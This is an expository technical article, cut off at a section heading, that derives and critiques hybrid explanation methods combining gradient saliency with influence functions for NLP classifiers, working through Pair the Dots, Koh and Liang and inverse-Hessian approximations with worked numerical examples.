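# Combining influence functions and saliency scores to explain the predictions of language-processing models

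## Saliency scores and influence functions: the two halves of the explanation

Saliency scores and influence functions are techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. A saliency score measures how sensitive a prediction is to one word of the input. An influence function estimates how much one training example affected the prediction. Researchers developed the two techniques separately, and hybrid methods combine them in a single explanation.

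A film review shows why both saliency scores and influence functions might be useful. The reviewer wrote that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to lower one's expectations. A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts into positive and negative, labelled this complaint positive. In *Pair the Dots*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) traced the error to the word "best". The classifier had learned in training to treat "best" as praise, so a fuller explanation would also point to the training reviews responsible. Meng and colleagues therefore ask which parts of which training examples make the model's prediction sensitive to which part of the input.

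### From words to label probabilities

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token $x_t$ in a table and replaces it with an embedding $e_t$, a list of $d$ numbers. The layers of the network combine these embeddings into a single vector, and a final layer turns that vector into one raw score per label, called a logit and written $z_y$ for label $y$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

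$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c)}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest probability. Its parameters, written $\theta$, are all the numbers that can change during training, usually including the embedding table. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over the training examples. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. BERT, a 2018 language model used in much of this research, fits this description once it is trained further for classification.

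Embeddings matter here because they are continuous. Although the word "best" can't be changed slightly, anyone with access to the model can change its embedding by a tiny amount and measure how the label's score changes.

### Gradient saliency

The gradient records that response. Let $S_y$ be the score of label $y$, either the logit or the probability. The gradient for token $t$ is

$$g_t = \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial e_t}$$

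The gradient $g_t$ is again a list of $d$ numbers, one for each dimension of the embedding. Close to the actual input, the network behaves roughly like the linear function $g_t^\top e_t + b$, so the gradient acts like a coefficient in a linear model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adopted the method from image recognition, where it had been used to highlight pixels, and tried it on three recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had a high saliency in all three.

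Computing the gradients for all the tokens takes only one forward pass, from embeddings to logits, and one backward pass, whereas deleting the words one by one would take a separate run of the model for each.

The gradient has to be taken for a particular label, and papers differ in which one they choose. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) differentiates the logit of the correct label, while *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which describes a defence against triggers hidden in language models, uses the label that the model predicted. The choice makes no difference when the model is right, but it matters a good deal for the misclassified review. Meng and colleagues used the label that the model wrongly predicted, because they wanted to find the word on which the mistake depended.

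A gradient with several hundred entries is useful as an explanation only after it is reduced to one number per token. The table shows the usual reductions for two invented tokens with two-dimensional embeddings.

| Reduction | Token A: gradient (3, −3), embedding (1, 2) | Token B: gradient (1, 1), embedding (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the entries | 0 | 2 |
| Mean of the entries | 0 | 1 |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 6 | 2 |
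| L2 norm (root of the sum of squares) | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Gradient times input (dot product with the embedding) | −3 | 3 |

The sum and the mean rank tokens in the same order, since they differ only by the factor $d$. Both keep a sign, but entries of opposite sign cancel, so token A's saliency is zero even though the score is more sensitive to A than to B. The norms avoid this cancellation but lose the sign, so they cannot distinguish a token that supports the label from one that counts against it. Gradient times input keeps a sign and also uses the embedding itself. Meng and colleagues use the sum, and *Unmasking Backdoors* uses the L2 norm.

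The choice of reduction can also reverse the result on real inputs. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran several methods on one film review with one BERT model. The token "eastwood" ranked as the most important in the review under the L2 norm and the least important under gradient times input. They also point out that saliency scores can differ depending on whether they are computed for a logit or a probability, because the probability of one label depends on the logits of all the others.

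A gradient also measures how sensitive the score is to a word at one point, which can differ from how much the word contributed to the score. Li and colleagues found an example in the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simplest network gave the second clause higher saliency but classified the sentence as very negative, so it must have relied on the first clause. A gradient can also miss a word's contribution. If the word raised the score to a ceiling where it levels off, the gradient there is zero.

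*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, an all-zero embedding) to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. The scores add up to the change in the model's output between baseline and input, so a word that raised the output can still receive a high score when the output has levelled off.

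### The influence function

Influence functions explain a prediction through the training data. They approximate the effect of leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one training example, training the model again on the rest, and comparing the two models' predictions on the test input. Retraining measures the example's effect directly, but ranking a whole training set takes one retraining per example. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used a deliberately small training set for a BERT sentiment model, and ranking it this way would still have taken 10,000 retrainings.

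Statisticians found a way around this in the 1970s and 1980s, for problems with as few as 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. The method considers a very slight change in an example's weight, rather than its deletion, and uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would change.

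Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, each a text with its label, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new optimum is

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

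For a small $\epsilon$ the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the difference and expand both gradients to first order around $\hat\theta$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \left[ H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta) \right] \Delta \approx 0$$

Here $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Two terms drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ already minimises $R$, and $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\,\Delta$ is negligible because $\Delta$ shrinks along with $\epsilon$, which makes the product of the order of $\epsilon^2$. What remains is $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving for $\Delta$, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ go to zero gives the influence of the example on the parameters:

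$$I(z, \hat\theta) = \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that raises the loss on $z$ fastest, and the minus sign reverses it, so giving $z$ more weight moves the parameters to fit $z$ better. The inverse Hessian then rescales the move, lengthening it in directions where the average training loss hardly changes and shortening it where that loss would climb steeply. Since the formula contains the gradient of the example's own loss, a training example that the model already fits almost perfectly has little influence. Conversely, Koh and Liang note that examples with a high loss, including outliers, can dominate.

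Each example carries a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, so removing one corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the estimated change in the parameters is $-\frac{1}{n} I(z, \hat\theta)$. (Meng and colleagues at one point equate removal with $\epsilon = -1$, but their approximation contains the correct factor.)

Influence functions only approximate the effect of removing a data point, as a small example shows. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to ten data points with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best fit is the mean of the points, say 5, and the Hessian is 1. A data point of 14 has an influence of $-(5 - 14) = 9$, so the predicted shift in the mean from removing it is $-9/10 = -0.9$. The nine remaining points sum to 36 and have a mean of 4, so the actual shift is $-1$. The estimate is a tenth too small, and with a thousand points it would be a thousandth too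 small.

A shift in millions of parameters explains nothing to a reader, so the last step is to translate it into a shift in something of interest. The chain rule does this. Write $v$ for the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$. The influence of $z$ on that loss is then

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = v^\top I(z, \hat\theta) = -v^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

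In this step, any differentiable function of the parameters can replace the loss, including a saliency score. This substitution makes one family of hybrid methods possible.

Throughout, a positive influence means that upweighting the training example raises the measured quantity. Removing the example has the opposite effect. A positive influence on the test loss marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) spell out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, while a positive influence on the probability of a label marks an example that supports the label. Published scores do not always follow this convention. Han and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the formula for the test loss, so a positive score in their paper marks an example that supports the prediction.

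The Hessian makes influence functions slow to compute. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, so a neural network's Hessian is far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang approximate the vector $H^{-1}v$ without building the matrix, using repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per test example and then need only one dot product for each training example. Even so, Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score their 10,000 training examples against a single test input, with two thirds of BERT's layers frozen.

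The derivation also assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and curves upward in every direction, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that an inverse exists. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, which meets the assumptions, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for how well the estimates work on a model the size of BERT, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and Koh and Liang resumed training from the existing parameters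 after each removal instead of retraining from scratch. Later work has raised doubts about both influence estimates in deep networks and saliency scores.

### What each half leaves out

For the misclassified review, a saliency score only identifies "best" as important. Han and colleagues describe the gap as the difference between which inputs were important to the model and why they were important. "Best" would get the same high score whether the training data contained hundreds of reviews that used it as praise or a handful of mislabelled ones, and the two cases need different fixes.

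An influence function traces a prediction back to the training data but scores each training example as a whole. If a long training review has a high influence score, the score does not show which of its words were responsible. It also does not show which word of the test input was involved, because the formula measures the effect on the loss for the whole input. A training review could influence the prediction through "enjoying" or "film" and have nothing to do with "best".

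A reader might hope to connect the two explanations by finding the salient token and then looking for it in the influential examples. Han and colleagues tested whether the explanations fit together this way. They deleted a token from each test input, recomputed the influence scores, and checked how many of the top 0.1% of training examples stayed in the top group. On 50 film-review sentences, 65% stayed when they deleted the token that most supported the prediction, compared with 84% when they deleted a token of median saliency. We would expect this difference if salient tokens determine which training examples matter.

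The pattern did not hold in natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On 30 test pairs, deleting the most supportive token left 46% of the top group in place, but deleting the token that counted most against the prediction left only 33%. The samples are small, but matching by eye looks reasonable when the decision depends on single words and unreliable when it depends on how words relate to each other. This is a reason to connect the two scores mathematically.

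### Hybrid methods as a category

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) call such combinations hybrid methods in their survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. They classify explanation methods by where the explanation comes from. Training-based methods identify the training examples responsible for a prediction. They include influence functions and methods that retrieve the training examples closest to the input in the model's internal representation. Test-based methods identify the responsible part of the input, and they include saliency scores, attention weights and written explanations. Hybrid methods identify the training examples that lead the model to attend to a particular part of the input.

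The survey lists dozens of works under the test-based heading and only one under the hybrid heading, the paper by Meng and colleagues. Yuxian Meng, Eduard Hovy and Jiwei Li co-wrote both, so the category began as a description of their own method. Its definition is therefore narrow, covering methods that start from a salient token in the test input and work back to the training data, but not methods that look for the important words inside a training example.

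A more recent scheme, from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, has three categories and no hybrid one: feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution, which scores the internal parts of a model, such as neurons and layers. They argue that all three rely on the same few techniques, including gradients, but that separate research communities have developed them in isolation. They leave the question of how to use the types together to future research.

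## Theory: tracing a salient test token back to training examples

A saliency score depends on the model's parameters, which depend on the training data. Meng and colleagues' hybrid method uses both dependencies. It finds the salient token in a test input, estimates how much each training example contributes to that token's saliency, and then estimates which words in the training example account for that contribution. For the misclassified film review, the method produces a list of training reviews that make the classifier sensitive to "best", with one word marked in each.

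### Influence on a saliency score

The method starts from $S_y$, which in this paper is the probability of label $y$. Meng and colleagues take its gradient with respect to each token's embedding and add up the entries:

$$s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial e_{t,j}}$$

The salient token is the one with the largest sum. Since the sum keeps its sign, a token with a large negative score falls to the bottom of the ranking, even if the prediction is very sensitive to it.

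For a fixed test input, $s_t$ is a function of $\theta$ alone, so it can take the place of the test loss in the influence formula:

$$I(z, s_t) = \frac{d\, s_t(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla_\theta s_t^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta s_t$ converts the estimated shift in the parameters into a change in saliency, so a positive result means that $z$ raises the token's saliency. Meng and colleagues compute this influence for the training examples and treat the highest-ranked ones as the reason the model responds to the token.

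For a fixed token such as "best", the formula estimates how much the token's saliency would fall if a given training review were removed. It does not estimate whether another word would then become the salient token, or whether the predicted label would change.

### Reducing the gradient to one number

Meng and colleagues write their formula with the whole gradient $w$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $s_t$ stands above. The derivative of $w$ with respect to the parameters is a table of mixed second derivatives. Each entry differentiates $S_y$ once by an embedding entry and once by a parameter:

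$$\frac{\partial^2 S_y}{\partial \theta_k \, \partial e_{t,j}}$$

With the full table, the formula gives $d$ separate influences for every training example. These can't be used directly to rank the examples, so the gradient must first be reduced to one number.

Software for training neural networks can compute $\nabla_\theta s_t$ without storing the table of second derivatives. One backward pass computes the gradient, a sum turns it into $s_t$, and a second backward pass through the whole calculation gives $\nabla_\theta s_t$, a vector with one entry per parameter. If training also adjusts the embedding table, the second pass must also differentiate through the embedding $e_t$, because training then moves the point at which the first pass takes the gradient.

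Reducing first saves a lot of time, since every vector needs its own multiplication by the inverse Hessian. The standard BERT model has 768 embedding dimensions, so without the reduction, one token would need 768 of these multiplications.

The choice of reduction affects which training examples come out on top. Any reduction that depends only on the gradient $g_t$ leads to a weighted sum over the embedding dimensions:

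$$\nabla_\theta s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_j \, \nabla_\theta g_{t,j}$$

Meng and colleagues use a sum, so every $c_j$ is 1. Sun and colleagues present the same method in their 2021 survey but use a norm instead of the sum. For the L2 norm, $c_j$ is $g_{t,j}/\lVert g_t \rVert$, so the dimensions with the largest gradients count most.

The invented token A in the table of reductions has gradient $(3, -3)$. If a training example moves this gradient by $(1, -1)$ per unit of extra weight, its influence on the sum is $1 - 1 = 0$ and its influence on the L2 norm is $(3 + 3)/4.24 = 1.41$. The prediction has become more sensitive in both dimensions, but only the norm increases. A positive influence on the norm always means greater sensitivity, whereas a positive influence on the sum can also mean that a negative score has moved towards zero.

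Another difference is that Meng and colleagues differentiate the probability, while the survey differentiates the logit when it introduces gradient saliency. This changes what the influence score measures.

### How confidence enters the score

An invented example with two input features in place of word embeddings makes the difference visible. A logistic regression model assigns label 1 the probability $p = \sigma(a)$, where $a = \theta^\top x$ and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. Let the parameters be $(2, -1)$ and the test input $(1, 1)$. Then $a = 1$ and $p = 0.731$. To keep the arithmetic short, set $H$ to 0.1 times the identity matrix, so that multiplying by its inverse means multiplying by 10. (A real Hessian would come from the training data.)

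The probability-based saliency of feature 1 is the derivative of $p$ with respect to $x_1$:

$$s_1 = p(1-p)\,\theta_1 = 0.197 \times 2 = 0.393$$

Differentiating again, this time with respect to the parameters, gives two terms, because $\theta_1$ appears in the formula directly and also inside $p$:

$$\nabla_\theta s_1 = p(1-p)\left[(1, 0) + \theta_1 (1 - 2p)\,(1, 1)\right] = (0.015, -0.182)$$

A training example $x$ with label 1 has the loss gradient $-(1 - p_x)\,x$, where $p_x$ is the model's predicted probability of label 1 for that example. For $x = (1, 0)$, $p_x$ is 0.881 and the gradient is $(-0.119, 0)$. This example's influence on the saliency is therefore $-10 \times 0.015 \times (-0.119) = 0.018$.

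On the logit, the saliency of feature 1 is its weight, $\theta_1 = 2$, and the gradient of this saliency with respect to the parameters is $(1, 0)$. The table compares the two versions for three training examples, all with label 1.

| Training example | Gradient of its loss | Influence on probability-based saliency | Influence on logit-based saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): feature 1 only | (−0.119, 0) | +0.018 | +1.19 |
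| (0, 1): feature 2 only | (0, −0.731) | −1.33 | 0 |
| (1, 1): both features | (−0.269, −0.269) | −0.45 | +2.69 |

In the logit column, as most readers would expect, training examples with feature 1 and label 1 raise the weight of feature 1, and an example without the feature does not change it. But in the probability column, the example without feature 1 has by far the largest effect, and the example with both features lowers the saliency.

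This happens because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which measures how steep the sigmoid curve is and shrinks as the model becomes more certain. More weight on $(0, 1)$ raises $\theta_2$, which moves the test input's predicted probability of label 1 closer to 1, where it responds less to every feature, including feature 1. More weight on $(1, 0)$ also makes the model more confident. It adds 0.234 to the saliency by raising $\theta_1$ and subtracts 0.217 by raising the model's confidence, for a net increase of 0.018 after rounding.

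The same split holds for any model with two labels. Let $a$ be the difference between the two logits and $r_t$ the saliency of token $t$ computed on $a$. Then $s_t = p(1-p)\,r_t$, and the product rule gives

$$I(z, s_t) = p(1-p)\left[I(z, r_t) + (1 - 2p)\, r_t\, I(z, a)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of $z$ on how strongly the logits respond to the token. The second is the effect of $z$ on the model's confidence, which does not depend on whether $z$ contains the token. This second term is zero at $p = 0.5$. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor $1 - 2p$ approaches $-1$, so for a token that favours the label, the training examples that most strengthen the prediction move down the ranking. The method would then penalise some of the examples that an explanation ought to include, especially for test inputs that the model classifies with near certainty.

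Computing the saliency on the difference between two logits removes the confidence term, but it doesn't guarantee a zero for every example that lacks the feature. A real Hessian usually has off-diagonal entries, which link the weights of features that occur together in the training data, so a shift in one weight also shifts the other.

### Editing a training example

To find the responsible words in a training example, Meng and colleagues ask what would happen if its text were different. Let $\tilde z$ be an edited version of $z$ with the same label. Moving a small weight $\epsilon$ from $z$ to $\tilde z$ has the effect

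$$I(z, \tilde z, s_t) = I(\tilde z, s_t) - I(z, s_t) = -\nabla_\theta s_t^\top H^{-1}\left[\nabla_\theta L(\tilde z, \hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\right]$$

This formula comes from Koh and Liang, who point out that the edit can be large as long as the weight is small. The formula therefore suits text, although they tested edits on images and not on discrete data.

For the score of a single word, the edit replaces word $x_k$ with the unknown-word token, a placeholder that stands for words outside the model's vocabulary. An embedding of zeros would also do. The word's influence is the influence of the original example minus that of the version without the word:

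$$I(x_k, s_t) = I(z, s_t) - I(\tilde z_k, s_t)$$

A positive score means the word's presence in the training example raises the saliency of the test token. Scoring a 20-word training sentence takes 21 loss gradients, one for the original and one for each edited version. The slow step is computing the product of the inverse Hessian and $\nabla_\theta s_t$, but this product is the same for every version, so it only has to be computed once.

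In the invented example, the training example $(1, 1)$ has an influence of 2.69 on the logit-based saliency of feature 1. Erasing feature 1 leaves $(0, 1)$, whose influence is 0, so feature 1's word score is $2.69 - 0 = 2.69$. Erasing feature 2 leaves $(1, 0)$, whose influence is 1.19, so feature 2's word score is $2.69 - 1.19 = 1.50$.

Feature 2 gets this score even though it has no direct effect on the weight of feature 1. It counts against label 1, so its presence makes the example harder to fit. This enlarges the loss gradient, which pushes the weight of feature 1 up further. Similarly, a word in a training review can score highly because it makes the review harder to fit, even if its meaning is unrelated to the test token's. The two features' scores add up to 4.19, more than the example's total influence of 2.69, so they are not shares of that total.

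Two of the published formulas appear to have maximisation and minimisation swapped. By Meng and colleagues' definition above, a positive $I(z, \tilde z, s_t)$ means that the edit raises the saliency, so an edit meant to lower it should minimise this quantity. They search for such edits in order to break predictions, but they write a maximisation. For the opposite goal, raising a token's saliency for a wrong label, they write a minimisation.

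The error may go back to Koh and Liang. They define replacement as moving weight from $z$ to $\tilde z$, so a full replacement has $\epsilon = +1/n$. But their formula for the resulting parameter change has the factor $-1/n$. Their next formula, for small edits, has the correct sign. With the misprinted factor, a maximisation would indeed lower the saliency. Meng and colleagues' code probably had the right sign, since accuracy moved in the intended direction when they retrained their models on the edited examples.

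They also give removal a weight of $-1$ instead of $-1/n$. This error matters less, because it scales the influence of every training example by the same factor and so can't change their ranking. The survey by Sun and colleagues also misprints the word score, putting the influence of the edited example where the original's should be.

### Why the method uses gradients

Meng and colleagues rule out LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, three widely used feature attribution methods, for finding the salient token, arguing that these are "not differentiable with respect to training examples". The saliency score does need a derivative with respect to the parameters through which the training data acts, because the influence formula contains $\nabla_\theta s_t$. But it is doubtful that the three methods fail to meet this requirement.

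*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME scores the words in a text. LIME makes many copies of the text, 5,000 by default, and deletes random words from each. It runs the model being explained on every copy, then fits a linear model that predicts that model's output from the words that remain, giving more weight to copies with fewer deletions. A word's score is its coefficient in this linear model.

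If the deleted words stay fixed, fitting the linear model by least squares makes each coefficient a weighted sum of the model's outputs on the copies $x^{(i)}$:

$$\beta_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, f(x^{(i)}; \theta)$$

The numbers $a_{t,i}$ depend only on the deletions, so the derivative of $\beta_t$ is a sum of ordinary gradients with the same weights, and LIME would not need the mixed second derivative. Mardaoui and Garreau prove the closely related result that, as the number of copies grows, the coefficients converge to values that are linear in the model being explained. For a model with a single attention layer, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) writes these limiting values as a function of the model's parameters.

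The proof by Mardaoui and Garreau leaves out a feature-selection step that often limits LIME's output to a few words. When a word drops out of the selection, its score jumps to zero, and the score has no derivative at that point. Without this step, the main objection to LIME is the amount of computation it requires, because differentiating one score means differentiating the model's outputs for thousands of copies of the text.

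The result would also depend on LIME's own settings. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's tests, the coefficient of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as they widened the bandwidth, the setting that controls how quickly the weight falls with each deletion. The random deletions would also have to stay the same throughout, or the noise from drawing new ones could easily hide the effect of one training example.

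For simple models, the choice between LIME and gradients may hardly matter. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient when the function being explained is linear. In that case, both methods would trace a feature back to the same training examples.

The case against LRP and DeepLIFT is no stronger. Both pass a relevance score backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons by ratios of weighted activations. These ratios are also differentiable, except where a denominator reaches zero or a stabilising term changes sign. Deleting the token and measuring the drop in the label's probability is even simpler, and the derivative of that drop is the difference between two ordinary gradients. Sun and colleagues state the requirement more mildly than the original paper, calling a differentiable method preferable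 and adding that integrated gradients would also work.

A missing derivative doesn't always prevent an influence calculation. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink where the derivative doesn't exist. Influence estimates that ignored the kink overestimated the effect of removing examples. When Koh and Liang used a smooth approximation of the loss for the influence calculation only, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95. Gradient saliency remains the most convenient choice for a hybrid method, but the mathematics doesn't rule out others.

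### Computing the inverse-Hessian product

The slow step is multiplying $v = \nabla_\theta s_t$ by the inverse Hessian. Meng and colleagues follow Koh and Liang in using a stochastic recursion called LiSSA. The vector they want, $u = H^{-1}v$, satisfies $Hu = v$, and therefore also $u = v + (I - H)u$. The recursion starts from $u_0 = v$ and applies the right-hand side again and again:

$$u_j = v + (I - H)\,u_{j-1}$$

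Each step adds one more term of the series $v + (I - H)v + (I - H)^2 v + \dots$, the matrix version of a geometric series. A step needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector. Computing this product on a randomly drawn training example instead of the whole training set reduces computation. Once $u$ has converged, the influence of each training example is $-u^\top \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$.

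In the logistic regression example, the curvature is 0.1 in every direction. Starting from $v = 1$, the recursion gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, coming within one per cent of the correct answer, 10, after 43 steps. With a curvature of 2.5, the correct answer is 0.4, but the recursion gives 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44, and the swings keep growing.

The series converges for every $v$ only if all the eigenvalues of $H$, which are the loss's curvatures along the principal directions of $H$, lie between 0 and 2. The usual condition in the literature is stricter. *HyperINF* (2024), which proposes another approximation of the inverse, cites a proof of convergence for Hessians with no eigenvalue above 1, and notes that later work questions the recursion's stability in practice. Meng and colleagues state no condition. Koh and Liang state one in a footnote, where they advise scaling the loss down if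 the curvature is too large.

Zhu and Cangelosi give the recursion with this scaling and with damping:

$$u_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(H + \lambda I)\right)u_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scaling factor and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. This version converges to $\alpha^{-1}(H + \lambda I)^{-1}v$, so the result needs to be multiplied by $\alpha$. Omitting this step would inflate all the influence scores by the same factor without changing their order.

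Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, estimated the largest eigenvalue for several trained models, using a variant of the Hessian described below. It was about 270 for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and about 780, 1,600 and 5,600 for three language models with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. Without scaling, the recursion would diverge on all four. The small $\alpha$ needed to prevent this requires many steps, because the number of steps grows with $1/(\alpha\lambda)$. With a damping constant of 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 150 steps for ResNet-18 and at least 2,000 for Mistral, the language model with the largest eigenvalue.

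Negative eigenvalues, which can occur when training stops short of a true minimum, make the series grow without limit however small $\alpha$ is. For example, a curvature of $-0.1$ gives a factor of 1.1 per step. Damping fixes this only if $\lambda$ is larger than the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue.

Klochkov and Liu therefore use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits and ignores the curvature of the network that produces them. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues for the standard classification loss. Using it changes what the influence scores approximate, from leave-one-out retraining to a form of further training that starts from the finished model and penalises moving away from it.

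Random sampling adds another condition for convergence. The sampled Hessians equal the full Hessian on average, which is why Meng and colleagues, like Koh and Liang, call the final estimate unbiased, but this doesn't guarantee that a single run will converge.

Suppose the model has one parameter, and the loss has a curvature of 0 on nine training examples and 5 on the tenth. The average curvature is 0.5, which is safely below 1, and the correct answer for $v = 1$ is 2. In nine steps out of ten, the recursion adds 1 to the previous value, and in the other step it multiplies the previous value by −4 before adding 1. The average over all possible runs converges to 2, but any single run soon reaches enormous positive and negative values, and averaging ten or even a hundred runs would not help.

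Koh and Liang's footnote excludes this case, because it limits the curvature of every single training example and not just the average. For a deep network this is hard to check. Klochkov and Liu instead derive a minimum batch size, the number of training examples to average over in each step. Under assumptions that they test on several models, a sufficient size is

$$|B| \geq C\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$$

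where $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ the largest of them, and $C$ a constant of about 2. The requirement is mild for language models, for which every token counts as a separate example. The recommended minimum was between 30 and 200 tokens, so a single long passage can be enough. A text classifier has only one label per text and gets no such help. Among the image classifiers, which are in the same position, ResNet-50 needed 5 images per step and ResNet-18 needed 100.

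Meng and colleagues describe a recursion that draws one training example per step, and average several runs to reduce noise. Their description includes no scaling, damping or larger batches. But they choose the number of steps so that the estimate stabilises, so they would have noticed an outright divergence.

Using single examples, Koh and Liang closely matched actual retraining with ten runs of 5,000 steps, and even one run identified the most influential training images. However, they tested this on logistic regression, where the curvature has a known limit. The accuracy of the inverse-Hessian products for the BERT models in *Pair the Dots* is unknown.

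### Influence on other explanations

The same derivation works for quantities other than saliency, and later work has applied it to some of them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses it to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The paper mainly studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns: if token B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. It replaces the test loss with a function that measures how well a head does this, and restricts the gradients and the Hessian to that head's parameters.

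They then tested the scores by retraining four models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential training examples, at most a tenth of the data, delayed or weakened the formation of the heads. Duplicating those examples sped it up, while doing the same with random examples had little effect. Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

This is good evidence that influence functions can work for a quantity other than the loss. It only partly applies to *Pair the Dots*, because Chen and colleagues changed large groups of training examples at once and measured a property of the model, whereas the saliency of "best" is measured for one word in one review. The models trained without the influential examples also eventually caught up, so those examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed.

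Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, ask which training examples shape a given explanation. The explanation can be of any kind, as long as there is a way to measure how much two explanations differ. They write that they know of no earlier work on this question, although Meng and colleagues had answered it for gradient saliency four years earlier. They define a set of training examples as having a strong influence on an explanation if training without the set would change the explanation significantly, on average over the randomness of training.

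Their algorithm trains the model on one example at a time, in random order, and recomputes the explanation after every step. It credits any change in the explanation to the example the model has just seen. An example's score is its average credit over many passes through the data and many random starting points. The algorithm needs neither the inverse Hessian nor the derivative of the explanation. LIME would fit easily into this scheme.

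The drawback is having to recompute the explanation after every training step. The score also counts changes throughout training, including early ones when the network is still close to random, whereas an influence function measures the effect of a small change in a training example's weight at the end of training.

Artelt and Hammer tried the algorithm on counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to change for a better outcome, such as loan approval. They used small neural networks and two tabular datasets, one with 442 diabetes patients and one with 1,000 credit applicants. They scored the training examples by their effect on the cost of recourse, meaning the size of the required change. They then removed between 1% and 30% of the examples, starting with those that increased it most, and retrained.

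The average cost fell in almost all cases. It often rose when they removed random examples, or the examples that mattered most for the model's accuracy. Their method reduced accuracy, but by less than removing the examples most valuable for accuracy did. In a second experiment, they looked for training examples that made recourse more costly for one sex than for the other. Removing these reduced the gap at least about as well as the accuracy-based method in nearly every comparison, though they ran this test only on the split of the credit data with the largest gap.

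Computing counterfactuals after every training step would have taken too long, so Artelt and Hammer used the gap between the two logits, which measures the model's confidence, as a stand-in for the cost of recourse. Their scores therefore favour training examples that make the model more certain of its rejections, whether or not those examples affect the features an applicant would have to change. Actual recourse costs fell after retraining, which suggests that the stand-in was good enough for these two datasets, but Artelt and Hammer offer no guarantee that it would be for others.

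## Theory: finding the words inside a training example that give it influence

Meng and colleagues start from a salient token in the test input. Other hybrid methods start from an ordinary influence score, which measures a training example's effect on the whole test prediction, and apply feature attribution to that score. For the misclassified film review, these other methods would mark the words that make a particular training review influential, without first choosing "best" in the test review.

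### The gradient of influence with respect to a training input

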